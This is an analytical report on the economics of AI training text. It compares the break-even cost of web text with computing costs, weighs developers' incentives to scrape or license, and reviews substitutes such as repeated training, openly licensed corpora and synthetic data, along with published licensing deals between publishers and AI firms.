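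An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second in theory and perhaps 400 trillion in a real training run. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, an operation costs about $1.4 × 10^-18, which makes the break-even price $0.84 per million tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters. Doubling the rent would double this price, and a chip that did twice the work for the same rent would halve it.

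At $0.84 per million tokens, a 70,000-word novel would cost 8 cents and a 2,000-word blog post about a fifth of a cent. The typists in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, paid $3.85 an hour, would cost about $1,600 per million tokens, about 1,900 times as much. Almost any payment large enough for a writer to notice would have made text the largest cost of the training run.

The break-even price rises with model size because a larger model uses more computation per token. The table compares three models of different sizes, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

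| Parameters | Break-even price per million tokens | Computing cost of the run | Cost of the text at $0.84 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $0.07 | $1.0 million | $12.6 million |
| 100 billion | $0.84 | $12.6 million | $12.6 million |
| 1 trillion | $8.40 | $126 million | $12.6 million |

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number used. The comparison also assigns the full cost of the text to one training run. A developer that bought text outright and trained ten similar models on it could pay ten times the break-even price before the text cost more than the computing.

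### More text and more chips

Suppose a developer that has been getting its text for free now has to pay the break-even price for its current model, and wants its next model to be just as good. Under the scaling law, a larger model can make up for less text. The total bill is lowest when α times the penalty for limited size, divided by β times the penalty for limited text, equals computing's share of the bill. With the exponents from the 2024 refit, the developer would make the model about 1.9 times as large and train it on about 40 percent less text. Its bill would rise by 72 percent, compared with 100 percent if it changed nothing.

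The calculation leaves out the cost of each use, which is higher for a larger model. Developers with many users therefore have a reason to train a small model on far more text than would minimize the training cost. Meta did this in 2024 with its smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Even at $0.84 per million tokens, that text would have cost over twelve times as much as the computing, as the table shows. Free text made small, heavily trained models like this one attractive.

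Free data also let developers discard or leave unused much of the text they collected. The RefinedWeb team kept about an eighth of what it took from Common Crawl. If it had paid for every page before filtering, each token it kept would have cost about eight times the listed price. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text, which would have been a strange choice if it had bought that text. A paying developer would have chosen its pages more carefully beforehand and trained on them more times.

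Free text left developers more money for chips and also increased demand for them, because every extra token needs processing. It made skilled staff more valuable too, since better filters could get more out of the same pages. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) mentions a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States, about twenty times the $24 billion it would cost to have typists write Llama 3's training text. The comparison shows which inputs developers expected to pay for, but it doesn't prove that they could have afforded to license the web.

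### Licensing first or scraping first

A developer that wants unlicensed text can negotiate a licence first, or copy the text and deal with any claims later. Licensing first costs the fee plus whatever the developer loses by launching late, while copying first costs the expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount.

The following calculation is only an illustration. The $100 million fee is the most that Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending on licences, and the $1.5 billion liability is the amount of Anthropic's settlement with authors. The other figures are invented.

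| | License first | Scrape first |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | $100 million | – |
| Profit lost to a six-month delay | $500 million | – |
| Expected liability (25% chance of $1.5 billion) | – | $375 million |
| Total | $600 million | $375 million |

On these figures, scraping is cheaper unless the chance of having to pay exceeds 40 percent. The delay accounts for most of the difference. If the developer could get its licences overnight, licensing would cost $100 million and would easily be the better choice. Agreements with a few large publishers might be almost that quick, but nobody could quickly reach agreements with the owners of millions of small sites.

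A much larger liability reverses the result. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are asserting 10.8 million works against OpenAI. Damages at the usual US statutory minimum of $750 a work would total $8.1 billion if a court counted each work separately and found all of them eligible. A 25 percent chance of owing that amount has an expected cost of about $2 billion, and licensing first is cheaper if the probability is above 7 percent. A developer in 2019 or 2020 could hardly have known which of these figures was closer to the truth.

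A start-up also has less to fear from a large judgment than an established company does. If it has $50 million and loses a case worth $8 billion, its investors lose the $50 million and the rights holders don't collect the rest. If the product succeeds, the claim comes years later, when the company has revenue to pay it. The gamble is therefore better for the developer, and worse for the rights holders, than the expected liability implies.

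Competition also encourages scraping. A developer that licenses first while its rivals scrape reaches the market later, with higher costs and probably less text. If they all scrape, a court ruling against scraping hurts them all, and none falls behind. Each may therefore scrape even if all of them would accept a rule that made everyone pay. OpenAI made a similar argument about countries in its March 2025 submission to the White House, saying that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

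Secrecy lowers the expected liability, since rights holders find it hard to sue over copying they can't detect. It also protects methods that competitors would like to copy. Developers would have that second motive even if every lawsuit ended, so a developer's silence doesn't prove that it fears lawsuits. But OpenAI did connect disclosure with bargaining when it complained in its UK submission that developers would have to reveal sensitive training details "to strengthen the negotiating position of copyright owners". Press Gazette also quotes a developer's warning that publicising such knowledge "would alter competitive dynamics between AI developers".

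Old pages are especially tempting to scrape. They already exist whether or not the developer pays, and archives outside the owner's control hold copies. The writer of a 2009 blog post may be impossible to find and has nothing else the developer needs. A news agency, by contrast, can stop supplying its hourly reports, so a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Developers also had reason to hurry, because a site that starts blocking crawlers can't take back the copies developers have already made. Those who expected the web to become more restricted had reason to copy more than they needed at the time.

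### What investors and developers said they relied on

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US Copyright Office in *Comments of a16z* (2023) that investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI over a decade or more. It argued that they had invested on the understanding that copyright law permitted any copying needed to extract statistical facts. It warned that the cost of actual or potential liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models, and that changing the rules would endanger future investment.

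Andreessen Horowitz predicted that any scheme paying rights holders more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For example, paying $10 each for ten billion works would cost $100 billion. But at the break-even price, ten billion blog posts of 2,000 words would cost only about $22 million. The forecast depends on developers paying far more for each work than it adds to a model. The firm has a point, though, because payments that developers could easily afford would be too small for most writers to notice.

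The Association of American Publishers, or AAP (2023), rejected the idea that generative AI developers were struggling start-ups. Some were worth $80 billion to $90 billion and had the largest technology companies among their investors. The AAP thought they could reasonably be expected to seek consent or buy licences.

The best-known statement that AI developers depend on copyrighted work comes from OpenAI (2024), in evidence to a House of Lords committee that is dated December 2023 and became news the following month. OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers nearly every kind of human expression. Copyrighted materials include licensed ones, such as a licensed newspaper archive, so this claim is narrower than the admission people often take it to be, that the models could not exist without free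 copying. In the same evidence, OpenAI listed licensed material as one of its three sources of training data, along with public information from the internet and information from users and human trainers.

In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America had so many AI start-ups and attracted so much investment "largely because the fair use doctrine promotes AI development". In its UK submission it wrote that investing in the United States had been possible because exceptions such as fair use protected AI development. It wanted Britain to adopt a broad exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. It added that a duty to license would favour the largest firms, which already own large stores of data.

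The European Commission's 2026 call for evidence on copyright received 432 responses, according to Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). In its *Contribution to the Commission's Call for Evidence on a Targeted Initiative* (2026), Google called access to the open web the "lifeblood" of AI development. It also described training content as often "fungible", meaning that one text can stand in for another, and argued that owners who opt out have no automatic right to a paid licence. Both descriptions can be true, because text is valuable in bulk even if a single page is worth very little. They also help Google's bargaining position, since the web's importance to AI supports an exception covering all of it, while fungibility supports refusing to pay any particular owner.

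In September 2026 the United States (2026) backed the developers in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. It argued that a mistaken ruling on fair use would hamper competition, because only the largest companies might be able to pay the licence fees.

All the companies making these statements stood to gain from free use, and most of them wrote after rights holders had begun to sue. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, among the supporters of OpenAI and Microsoft, while the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the plaintiffs. A 2019 investment memo that made free text a condition of the deal would be better evidence of reliance than a 2026 brief. Vinod Khosla's account of his first investment in OpenAI, which valued the company at $1 billion, doesn't suggest that settled law reassured him.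 He told his fund's investors that he realised "how foolhardy this looks", according to Fortune (2026).

### What happened to investment when the price rose

If investment depended on copying being free, it should have fallen once copying became expensive. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 offers a partial test. In April 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's for-profit business was worth nearly $1 trillion, more than ten times the highest figure AAP had given for any developer in December 2023. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to PayAuthors (2026), a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, Anthropic recorded the settlement in that filing and disclosed that authors and publishers who had opted out were suing separately.

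Other companies also warned their shareholders more plainly than before. Alphabet's previous annual report said that Google "may" face claims over AI training. PayAuthors notes that Alphabet's October 2026 quarterly report says Google is subject to such claims and will continue to be, though Alphabet set aside no money for them. Microsoft told investors that it might have to pay damages or sign licences that carry royalties. Rights holders also kept suing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits in that month.

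Investors kept funding the industry despite a $1.5 billion payment and the prospect of more payments. This is good evidence against the claim that any substantial copyright liability would destroy the industry. Investors might have put in even more without the lawsuits.

It is much weaker evidence about a charge for ordinary web pages. Anthropic's settlement concerned books from pirate libraries, and a developer can stop using those without giving up the web. Hendrix reports that, as of November 2026, the judge in the OpenAI case had not decided whether training on copyrighted material was fair use. Investors could therefore still expect public web text to remain free, and perhaps they invested for that reason. A developer can also absorb a one-off payment without changing how it trains, whereas a royalty on every future model would change the price of each additional training token.

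Valuations may also have risen because AI products improved and sold well, even if legal risk lowered them a little. Isolating the effect of copyright would require comparing similar developers under different copyright rules. OpenAI's comparison of American and European success doesn't do this, because the US and Europe differ in many other ways, such as the supply of venture capital.

### Why shared data made private data more valuable

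A developer that improves its model by crawling a public website gains no lasting advantage, because rivals can crawl the same site unless it has since restricted access. Competition then passes much of the benefit to users, through better or cheaper products, and to the owners of scarce inputs such as chips. Data that rivals can't obtain becomes more important because it is one of the few remaining ways to make a model different.

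User conversations, for example, show what people ask for, how they phrase it and where they correct the answer, and rivals can't crawl them. A company with many users collects them as a by-product of selling its service. Old web pages contain much more text but little information about how people use a chatbot.

Platform archives can be valuable even when anyone can read them, because the platform controls bulk access. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, gives examples in *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026). Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. X, formerly Twitter, gave its users' data to xAI while restricting outsiders. Google trained on YouTube videos and told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms of service. Reddit, whose users had chosen GPT-2's training pages for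 free, began charging developers for access.

Some companies that rely on free access to other people's pages restrict access to their own. This makes commercial sense because each company gains from free access to everyone else's data and from exclusive control of its own. Google had not needed to pay for most of the open web, but it told the European Commission that it was paying for specialised content that isn't public, including closed and offline datasets.

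Radsch argues that the advantage comes from combining kinds of data. She distinguishes four: a company's own data, including what its users produce; data licensed from others; material from the open web; and synthetic data. A company that controls a popular product can use the open web to build a model, licensed archives to improve it, and its users' behaviour to find out what to fix. The better model attracts more users, who produce more data. In her view, synthetic data doesn't break this loop, because making good synthetic data requires a good model.

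She also thinks legal uncertainty helps large companies. They can afford years of litigation, whereas a start-up may need clear law before anyone will fund it. Microsoft and Google also offer to cover copyright claims against their business customers, which makes their products safer to adopt than those of a small competitor that can't make the same promise. Licensing can add to the lead of companies that scraped while the web was open. They keep the old copies and buy access to new material, while a company that enters later has to pay for both or do without.

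OpenAI shares part of this diagnosis. In its UK submission, it warned that a licensing requirement would reward companies with large stores of data. But it concluded that Britain should allow more free copying, whereas Radsch sees the free copying of earlier years as one source of the incumbents' power. The disagreement is partly about who counts as an incumbent. OpenAI called itself a "medium-sized challenger" in 2025, while Radsch lists it among the dominant firms.

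Her paper is an argument about market structure and doesn't measure how much private data improves a model, or how quickly the gains shrink as a company collects more. She cites economists who think many proprietary datasets have substitutes, and her own review of licensing deals found that exclusive ones were extremely rare. She concedes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive if it remains non-exclusive. Her case is more convincing for data that no one sells, such as search queries and chatbot conversations.

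OpenAI's history also counts against the strongest version of her argument. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it had no search engine like Google's and no social networks like Meta's. It could catch up with both companies largely because the most important text was available to everyone. It now holds conversations from hundreds of millions of users, which newcomers can't crawl.

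## Could developers do without unlicensed web text?

A developer that wanted to avoid unlicensed web text could train on a smaller amount of text several times, use only openly licensed text, have a model generate new text, or pay people to write it. The better these alternatives work, the less rights holders can charge for licenses.

### How much public text is there?

The standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. They used Common Crawl's records to estimate that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and counted about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

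They then adjusted for quality and repetition, judging that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of the text left after removing duplicates and could train on it more than once. This gave a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that pace, a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, or at least sometime between 2026 and 2032. Training on text doesn't prevent anyone from using it again, so "running out" means only that a developer who wants a bigger training set has no unused public text to add.

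In the first year after the forecast, the growth of training datasets closely followed the trend. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. Alibaba's total may include repeated or generated text. At that rate, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027. Outsiders can't tell whether the datasets for the leading commercial models are growing this fast.

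Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding everything on social media platforms and in messaging apps would postpone the date by only about a year and a half. Training on private messages would also be a grave violation of privacy. Some fields are already short of data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, note that collections of mathematics, code and text in small languages are often orders of magnitude smaller than developers have the computing power to process.

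### Training on the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is to train on existing text more than once. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text about four times worked almost as well as using fresh text. Further passes helped noticeably up to about 16, and the gains ended at 40.

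Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly. They trained small models, with 23 million to 361 million parameters, on repeated text and worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. With more passes, the average value of the repeated tokens fell, and it reached half at roughly

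R = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where R is the number of passes, D the number of training tokens including repeats, and N the number of parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, R is between five and six by the formula, and slightly lower in the measurements. With 300, it is about ten. Ten passes at that point are worth one fresh pass plus nine half-passes, so a trillion distinct tokens do the work of about 5.5 trillion.

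Larger models get less out of a fixed collection. Lovelace and colleagues account for this by adding a fourth term to the scaling law, which in its simplest form is

P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of distinct tokens, and P is a constant fitted to the results. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text increases. In the fuller version of the formula, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

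They tested their law by planning a training run with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing. Under the ordinary scaling law, which counts repeated text as new, the best plan was a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. Under theirs, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted text better, with uncertainty about each next token equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 20.4 for the smaller model.

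Chai and Xiong's formula gives a much lower ceiling. For the same number of distinct tokens, it puts the best model at 164 million parameters and predicts that spending more on computing would make the result worse. But they considered only models with at least five training tokens per parameter, and the 2.2-billion-parameter model had fewer than one. Better training methods can also get more from the same text. Lovelace and colleagues cut the harm from repetition by about 70 percent by strengthening weight decay, which discourages a model from memorising. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that their improved method is equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

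A developer could therefore probably give up three-quarters of its text and train on the rest four times without losing much, which puts it in a strong position to refuse any one publisher's price. But it could not give up 99 percent, and repetition can't supply facts that are missing from the remaining text.

### Text with an open licence

The Common Pile, the successor to EleutherAI's The Pile, is the most ambitious English-language attempt to avoid unlicensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025) collected about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, software code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, which ruled out non-commercial licences.

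Ordinary web pages were the hardest to check for licensing. The team searched 52 of Common Crawl's collections for pages with a Creative Commons mark, but a page may carry the mark only because it shows a licensed photograph. So they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where all the content was open. They also dropped several well-known datasets because people often repost others' work under a licence they had no right to grant.

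| Collection | Size | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB | Mostly English, 30 sources |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB | More languages and much less English; incomplete licence records |
| KL3M | 3 TB | Almost entirely government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 TB | 12 sources, including forum posts without an open licence |

At four bytes a token, the Common Pile contains about 1.9 trillion tokens before filtering, an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3. To get a trillion training tokens from the filtered version, the team planned up to six passes over the better sources.

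They trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Comma on those trillion tokens and compared it with models of the same size, such as the first Llama, that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. Comma did better than all of them on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming and at questions that require academic knowledge. A second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2, even though the team had repeated the mixture, going over some sources 16 times.

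These rival models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3's newer 8-billion-parameter model beat Comma on most tests, but Alibaba trained it on 36 times as much text, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of licensing. Still, a developer restricted to open text would be competing with models like Qwen3.

In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the text, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered set of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most tests. The model trained on the openly licensed text of the Common Pile scored highest on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, but did significantly worse on tests of everyday common sense, including HellaSwag. Earlier research had linked HellaSwag scores to text from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and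 sports, and the Common Pile contains little of that. Universities and governments often publish under open licences, but people who write about their hobbies rarely think about licences, so their pages stay under ordinary copyright.

An open licence doesn't settle every objection either. Most authors who chose one had not considered AI training. Many licences also require anyone who reuses the text to name the author, and researchers are still working on how to trace a model's answer to the texts that shaped it.

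### Text written by models

Developers can generate enough text to train on. OpenAI's models were reportedly already producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But generated text can replace web text only if a model learns something from it.

Model-generated text can be useful training data if the generating model has good material to work from. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables or mathematics problems. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. Models trained on the best collection of ordinary web pages averaged 13.8 across 12 tests. Rewriting pages as tutorials raised the average to 14.3, and rewriting them as mathematics problems raised it to 15.3. The tests included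 school mathematics and questions about tables, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. A generator with 1 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion, so this kind of text is cheap to produce.

Developers who rewrite web pages still need web text, though. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages and mixed the results with more web pages. Their method gets more use out of each page, much as repetition does, and so lowers what a developer would pay for additional pages. Paraphrasing an unlicensed page may also pose legal problems. Kandpal and colleagues thought the legal position uncertain enough to leave out any text generated by a model that had learned from unlicensed work.

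The best-known warning against training on generated text concerns model collapse. According to the summary of Shumailov and colleagues' work in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), when each model in a series is trained on the previous model's output, the models gradually lose the features of the original human text, and their output becomes uniform and often meaningless.

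Sampling is one cause of model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain rare bird, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. A sample of a million sentences from the model still has a 37 percent chance of leaving the bird out. If it does, the next model cannot learn about the bird, and neither can any model after it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the text exactly, and training may not find the best version the model could represent. All three kinds of error build up from one generation to the next.

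Those experiments replaced the human text at each step, which a developer has no reason to do. Other researchers kept the human text and added the generated text to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews several studies in which the error then levels off. It also cites work that found collapse even with a mixture, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. The disagreement is partly about how much human text the mixture needs. Nobody disputes that models degrade when each generation is trained only on generated text. Developers who already hold trillions of tokens of human text can easily avoid that, so the risk of collapse gives them more reason to keep old copies of the web than to buy new pages.

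### Paid experts and answers that a program can check

The estimates of replacement cost suggest that paying people to write general text in bulk would be far too expensive. Commissioning text makes sense only where a small amount can teach a model something specific, such as how a tax lawyer works through a difficult case.

Reinforcement learning can replace much more human text where a program can check the answer. The model attempts a problem many times, the program runs the code or compares the result with the known solution, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model doesn't need a published solution to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from generated geometry problems alone.

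Reinforcement learning works only if a language model already solves a problem at least occasionally, and a model usually gets that far by pre-training on ordinary text. The method also needs answers that a program can check. A program can check whether a proof holds or software passes its tests, but not whether a eulogy suits the person who died. Developers may therefore need fewer additional web pages on mathematics and programming than they once did, but the method gives them little reason to change what they would pay for text on most other subjects.

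### What is hard to replace

A developer that combined open text, several training passes over it, generated exercises and paid experts would have a model that was good at science, law and code. But the developer would have too little of the everyday material that people put on personal sites and forums, and it could not easily commission what was missing because it wouldn't know what to request. For example, it could pay someone to explain how to repair a discontinued water pump, but only if it knew that users would ask about this.

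To cover recent events, a developer needs new text, either from news sites or from a news agency under contract. *Web Data Diminishes*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that blocking makes free web collections smaller and older, with the largest effect on news.

There is less text of every kind in languages other than English. Even Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. At that share, Epoch's 510 trillion tokens would include 6.6 trillion in Chinese, of which perhaps 0.7 to 2.7 trillion would be good enough to use. Norwegian has far less, and developers who want a model to write well in such a language have to use nearly everything they can find. A model trained mainly on English can make up for part of the shortage,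 as the Norwegian experiment with Mistral suggested, but it is unlikely to learn about local news and customs that nobody has described in English.

### AI-written pages

A growing share of pages on the open web also appears to contain AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl collections. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

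Using the same archive, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center got a much lower figure. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Some of the gap may come from method, since Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that detectors miss and left out very short pages, while Pew reported the share of pages that one detector flagged. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The two estimates are far enough apart that neither should be taken as exact.

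The share is higher among newer pages. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although it could date only 10 to 15 percent of pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 35 percent of websites newly published by mid-2025.

AI text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5 percent in the least central group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Openly licensed collections lack pages from these small, local and personal sites, so the part of the web that is hardest to replace is also filling with AI text fastest.

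It is less clear how much this lowers the value of the pages. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread, but they had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a modest fall. An AI-edited page can also contain new information. If a plumber asks a chatbot to tidy up her notes on a boiler, the page still records what she knows.

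A developer that crawls the web doesn't control the mixture of human and AI text it collects, whereas Niklaus and colleagues chose the source pages, format and proportion of the text they generated. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that nearly all proposed cures for model collapse assume that the developer runs the whole process, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. Detectors can help filter English text, but one that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15 percent of the AI text in a set of other languages. Discarding good pages by mistake also does the most harm in languages with little text online.

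Some companies have begun to look for text that was certainly written by people. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) repeats a report by the technology site 404 Media that the book-database firm ISBNdb was offering AI developers printed books from before 2022, and that buyers were taking between 1,000 and a million at a time. Web pages from before 2022 are just as free of chatbot prose, but their owners have had little chance to charge for them because Common Crawl still gives its copies away.

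## What do AI developers pay for, and at what price?

AI developers copy text for free, but they have also begun to pay some owners, mostly large publishers and platforms. For *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) collected 78 deals for text, images, music, video and other data from press reports, company filings and public announcements. They call the collection incomplete but representative. Whether it is representative is hard to check, because the parties keep most deals private.

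Most public deals have no published price. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, found a sum for only 16 of the 73 deals they examined. Those 16 total $677.3 million, using the lowest figure where a source gave a range.

The table lists some of the best-documented deals for text. Most of the details come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas and from Press Gazette, which keeps a running list of publishers' agreements. The terms of the Meta deal come from a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026). "Reported" marks a sum that comes from the press or another third party.

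| Seller and buyer | Sum | Term | What the buyer may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | Over $250 million in total (reported) | 5 years from May 2024 | Articles from its main US, British and Australian titles, including archives |
| News Corp, Meta | Up to $50 million a year (reported) | At least 3 years from March 2026 | US and British titles: archives for training, new stories for retrieval |
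| Reddit, Google | About $60 million a year (reported) | From February 2024, near its end by summer 2026 | A continuous feed of users' posts, for training and search |
| The New York Times, Amazon | $20–25 million a year (reported) | From May 2025, length not public | Articles and recipes for training; summaries and short excerpts for display |
| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | At least $16 million a year (reported) | Several years from May 2024 | Magazine articles for training and for answers in ChatGPT |
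| HarperCollins, Microsoft | $5,000 a book, half of it for the author (reported) | – | Nonfiction books for training |
| Informa, Microsoft | Over $10 million at first, then three annual payments | From May 2024 | Academic content and data, non-exclusively |

Informa published its figure in a trading update. News Corp and Meta confirmed their deal but would not discuss the terms, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*.

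OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own software, so the cash may be well below the reported total. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas classify the deal as exclusive and think exclusivity raises the price. But News Corp licensed some of the same titles to Meta less than two years later, so any exclusivity must have been limited.

### How the parties set a price

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish several pricing mechanisms. In per-unit pricing, the buyer pays for each book, song or minute of video. HarperCollins's deal, for example, was priced at $5,000 a title, and independent musicians have received €0.30 to €2 a track. The stock-image company Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures at 2 to 4 cents each. Most large text deals, such as those with News Corp and Reddit, are aggregate licences, in which the buyer pays a fee for access to a whole collection or feed for a set time.

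Developers also pay for work on data. They can hire a company such as Scale AI to label or clean existing material (service-based pricing), or they can order new material (commissioning). Mercor, which finds experts to produce training material, was earning about $450 million a year from such work in 2025, nine times what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp annually. This suggests that commissioned data is a bigger business than old articles, though Mercor's revenue comes from many customers and so doesn't show that any one developer values experts nine times as highly.

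The last mechanism is the open commons. Common Crawl, for example, provides text for free, which limits what anyone else can charge for similar text. The paper also describes exchanges in which users give their data in return for a free service. A website's terms of service give it rights over whatever people post, and it can later sell those rights, as Reddit did when it licensed posts to Google.

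All these sales face what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but can copy it once given access. If the seller refuses an inspection, the buyer must rely on a description. Sellers of poor data can write attractive descriptions too, so a cautious buyer offers less to everyone, and owners of good data may then decide not to sell.

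A buyer also can't tell from inspecting the material whether the seller owns it. Press Gazette points out that Reddit's posts probably include text copied from news sites, and that this text could end up in Google's training data under Reddit's licence.

Developers can usually test public web pages before deciding whether to pay for them. A developer has probably already copied a newspaper's old articles, for example, so it can test them as thoroughly as it likes. But already having a copy gives it less reason to buy.

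### What a million tokens costs

Dividing the fees by the amount of text gives a price that can be compared with the break-even price of $0.84 per million tokens. At the break-even price, text costs as much as computing for a model with 100 billion parameters.

The HarperCollins estimate requires only one assumption, that a book has 70,000 words, or about 93,000 tokens. The other two estimates below rest on rough guesses about how much text the seller supplies. News Corp's archives and five years of new articles might come to 10 billion tokens, a little less than the Norwegian newspapers in the National Library's experiment. For Reddit, the table assumes 500 billion tokens and fees totaling $150 million over two and a half years.

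| Deal | Assumed amount of text | Price per million tokens | Multiple of the break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | 93,000 tokens a book | $54,000 | 64,000 |
| News Corp, OpenAI | 10 billion tokens | $25,000 | 30,000 |
| Reddit, Google | 500 billion tokens | $300 | 360 |

If News Corp or Reddit supplies ten times as much text as assumed, its price is a tenth of the figure shown, still far above break-even. The HarperCollins price is of the same order as the roughly $3,000 a book in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, although Anthropic was paying for past copying.

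No developer could pay these rates for everything it trains on. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would cost $4.5 billion at Reddit's rate and $375 billion at News Corp's. Developers can afford these rates because they buy so little text. Ten billion tokens is less than 0.1% of Llama 3's training text, and adding it would barely change a model's average loss, according to the scaling law. A fee of $250 million therefore makes sense only if the articles are unusually useful for some questions, or if the contract gives OpenAI something besides training text.

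### What the buyer gets

Many contracts supply fresh text for retrieval. The Associated Press sends Google a real-time feed for the Gemini chatbot, and Agence France-Presse supplies the French developer Mistral with all its text stories in six languages. A developer could scrape many of the same stories from the web, but a feed arrives promptly and in a consistent format, and the supplier has agreed not to cut it off.

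Other contracts grant display rights, which let a chatbot show a publisher's content in its answers. Showing a newspaper paragraph is a more visible use than training on it, and a publisher can object to one use without objecting to the other. The Washington Post lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotes and links. Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Bild, also lets ChatGPT summarise paywalled articles. Le Monde's contract with Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions from web pages, allows its content to be used in answers but not for training.

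A licence also protects the developer from a lawsuit by the rights holder. Nobody has published how much of any fee pays for this protection. The timing of the deals suggests, but does not prove, that legal risk played a part. News Corp, for example, signed with OpenAI five months after The New York Times sued OpenAI. Jia and colleagues mark four of the 73 deals they study as under litigation and infer that the parties signed with a possible court case in mind.

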